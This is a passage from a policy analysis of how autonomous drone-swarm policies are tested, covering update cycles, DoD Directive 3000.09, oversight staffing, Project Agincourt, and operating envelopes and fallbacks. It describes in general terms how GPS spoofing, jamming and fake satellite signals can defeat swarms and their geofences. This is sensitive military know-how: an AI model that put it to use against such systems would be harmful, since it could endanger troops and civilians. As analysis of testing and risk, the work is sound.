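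Every update partly resets the count of clean missions, because a new version of the network may behave differently in situations that the old one handled well. The 300 missions flown with the old version are therefore no longer direct evidence of how the current one will behave. If designers update the policy once a week and fly ten test missions a day, no version will complete more than 70.

Behdin and colleagues, who argue that deployed policies should keep learning, give two commercial examples of frequent updates. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day, enough for 300 trials in less than a tenth of a second. Each cycle of deployment and data collection takes about two hours. Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers learns from each match. Before using it everywhere, Lyft ran long experiments that alternated between the old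 and new methods.

This isn't possible with drone swarms, because they are used too little and their errors are too serious. A bad policy update could lose every drone on its first mission, whereas a bad code suggestion wastes a few seconds. Armies can still borrow the idea of alternating versions by flying the old and new policies on the same range on the same day, which makes a large drop in performance easier to notice.

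They can also accept a weaker guarantee for an update than for a new system. Fifty-nine missions without a failure support a failure rate below 5 percent and take six days at ten missions a day. Combined with thousands of simulated missions that repeat every failure found so far, these tests would be a reasonable check on a small change, but they would not be enough for an update that gives the swarm a new kind of task.

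### What Directive 3000.09 requires of testing

The US rules on testing are in Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It applies to armed systems that select or engage targets with some autonomy but not to unarmed drones, so it would not apply to the six searchers.

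The directive requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must analyse unexpected behaviour that emerges from the system, and check that its AI is robust and that engineers can reprogram it quickly with new data. Once a weapon is in service, its owners must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for further tests. After software changes, testers must confirm that important safety features still work, using automated tools and simulation wherever feasible.

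These rules address most of the problems described above, but they don't specify how much testing is required. The directive sets no minimum number of missions and no maximum failure rate. Instead, it makes a senior research official responsible for setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A programme could therefore comply after 30 missions or after 3,000, depending on what its reviewers consider sufficient.

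Some of the rules also suit conventional software better than neural networks. The directive calls for extra tests of each new "operating state", which is easy to identify in a program that switches between searching, attacking and returning. A learned policy with a memory may have hundreds of changing internal numbers and no clear list of states, and retraining can alter how all of those numbers behave.

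Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Exceptions include certain defensive weapons that an operator supervises, and weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Retraining a swarm policy every few weeks against new jamming could often require a new review. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but the waiver does not mention the testing rules, which are in a separate section.

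In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* discussed what the update should contain. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September, but there appears to be no published replacement for the 2023 text as of early December.

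Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but the haste has critics. In a June 2026 letter, US senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops. He also warned that foreign adversaries could trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. The memorandum calls for both rapid deployment and rigorous testing, and it gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

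The directive makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is independent of the services that buy the weapons, largely responsible for judging the test results. The office develops the standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and evaluates whether the weapons under its oversight have met the standards. In a May 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called some of the office's functions redundant and ordered it to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous staff, but its duties under the directive stayed the same. The office now has fewer people to examine autonomous weapons, which are harder to test, though no study has measured how the cut affected those tests.

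Other parts of the Pentagon may take over some of the testing. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a Senate proposal, which is not law, for a new robotics command with its own authority over operational testing. This would give the organization that wants to use the drones a larger part in judging them. The command would know the battlefield well but would also have a reason to approve weapons quickly.

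Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons, counts combat as part of their evaluation. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the project's leaders as saying that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which systems expand. Combat provides the most realistic evidence, but troops and civilians suffer the consequences of any failures, and the results are hard to interpret unless somebody records every launch, including the unsuccessful ones.

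### Operating envelopes and fallbacks

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that testing does not need to cover every possible condition, since no army has tested a rifle, missile or aircraft that way. Engineers define an *operating envelope*, the range of conditions in which a system is approved for use, and test the system thoroughly within that range. A helicopter, for example, has a maximum wind speed for take-off. If conditions go beyond the envelope, the system switches to a *fallback*, a simple, safe behaviour such as landing or returning to base.

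The Department of Defense follows this reasoning in the directive, which requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time, an area and other limits that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must stop the attack or get further instructions from an operator.

An envelope also makes testing easier. If a swarm may fly in only two of the four levels of each factor, the number of conditions falls from 1,048,576 to 1,024. Flying each once takes about 100 days, and a pairwise design takes far less time. The reply is convincing for limits such as wind, temperature, flight time and remaining battery charge, because a drone can measure these itself and the enemy has little control over most of them.

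The first weakness is that a drone may be unable to detect when it has left the envelope. In the SwarmFuzz experiments, a false GPS offset of 5 to 10 metres was enough to cause collisions, and Yao and colleagues point out that most detection methods ignore offsets this small because ordinary GPS errors are just as large. No sensor measures whether the enemy is using a new tactic. The network's confidence is also an unreliable guide. In the video game experiments, an agent ran past the coin with no drop in confidence.

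Designers can add a separate program to detect unusual sensor readings, but it has to avoid false alarms. Suppose six drones each check once a second during a ten-minute mission, for a total of 3,600 checks. If each check independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, only about 3 percent of normal missions will finish without one. For 95 percent to finish without one, the rate has to fall to about 1 in 70,000. Testers can achieve this by making the program less sensitive, but it will then miss more of the readings that really are unusual.

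Sometimes even people would disagree about whether the swarm has left its envelope. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks, which scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the commander's approval to attack that formation extends to searching the area for single tanks that may have belonged to it. If the operators have not defined that limit, the policy cannot reliably detect when the swarm has crossed it.

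A second weakness is that the usual fallbacks depend on radio and satellite signals that the enemy has blocked. A drone cannot get instructions from its operator while its radio is jammed. It can try to return to base, but without satellite positioning, a position estimate from an ordinary motion sensor may be hundreds of metres off after five minutes. If the drone lands, the enemy may recover a working copy of its neural network. If it hovers until the signal returns, it uses up its battery.

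The drones in a swarm also have to fall back together, because a fallback that is safe for one drone can endanger the group if only some of them use it. If three of the six searchers detect a problem and turn for home while the other three notice nothing and continue, neither group knows what the other has decided without radio. The three that continue are now a smaller team than the policy trained with, and the three that turned back are crossing airspace where nobody expects them.

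Testers need evidence that the fallback works, and ordinary missions provide very little. If a swarm leaves its envelope in one mission out of 20, then 300 missions test the fallback only 15 times. Even if it works all 15 times, its failure rate could still be as high as 18 percent. Testers can trigger the fallback deliberately to get a larger sample, but only with causes they have thought of.

An enemy may also exploit a fallback that works as designed. If the drones go home whenever they detect jamming, an enemy can stop every mission with one cheap jammer. Commanders will then want to widen the operating envelope to include jamming, so the drones will again have to operate in conditions that are difficult to test.

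An envelope therefore protects best when the drone can enforce its limits without relying on a radio link, a satellite signal or its neural network. A timer that disarms the weapon after 15 minutes needs none of these, and engineers can test it on a bench thousands of times. A geographical boundary protects less well, because a drone receiving fake satellite signals may cross it while its receiver still shows a position inside. Neither limit prevents mistakes within the permitted time and area, so commanders still have to estimate how many people could be harmed there if the whole swarm fails at once.
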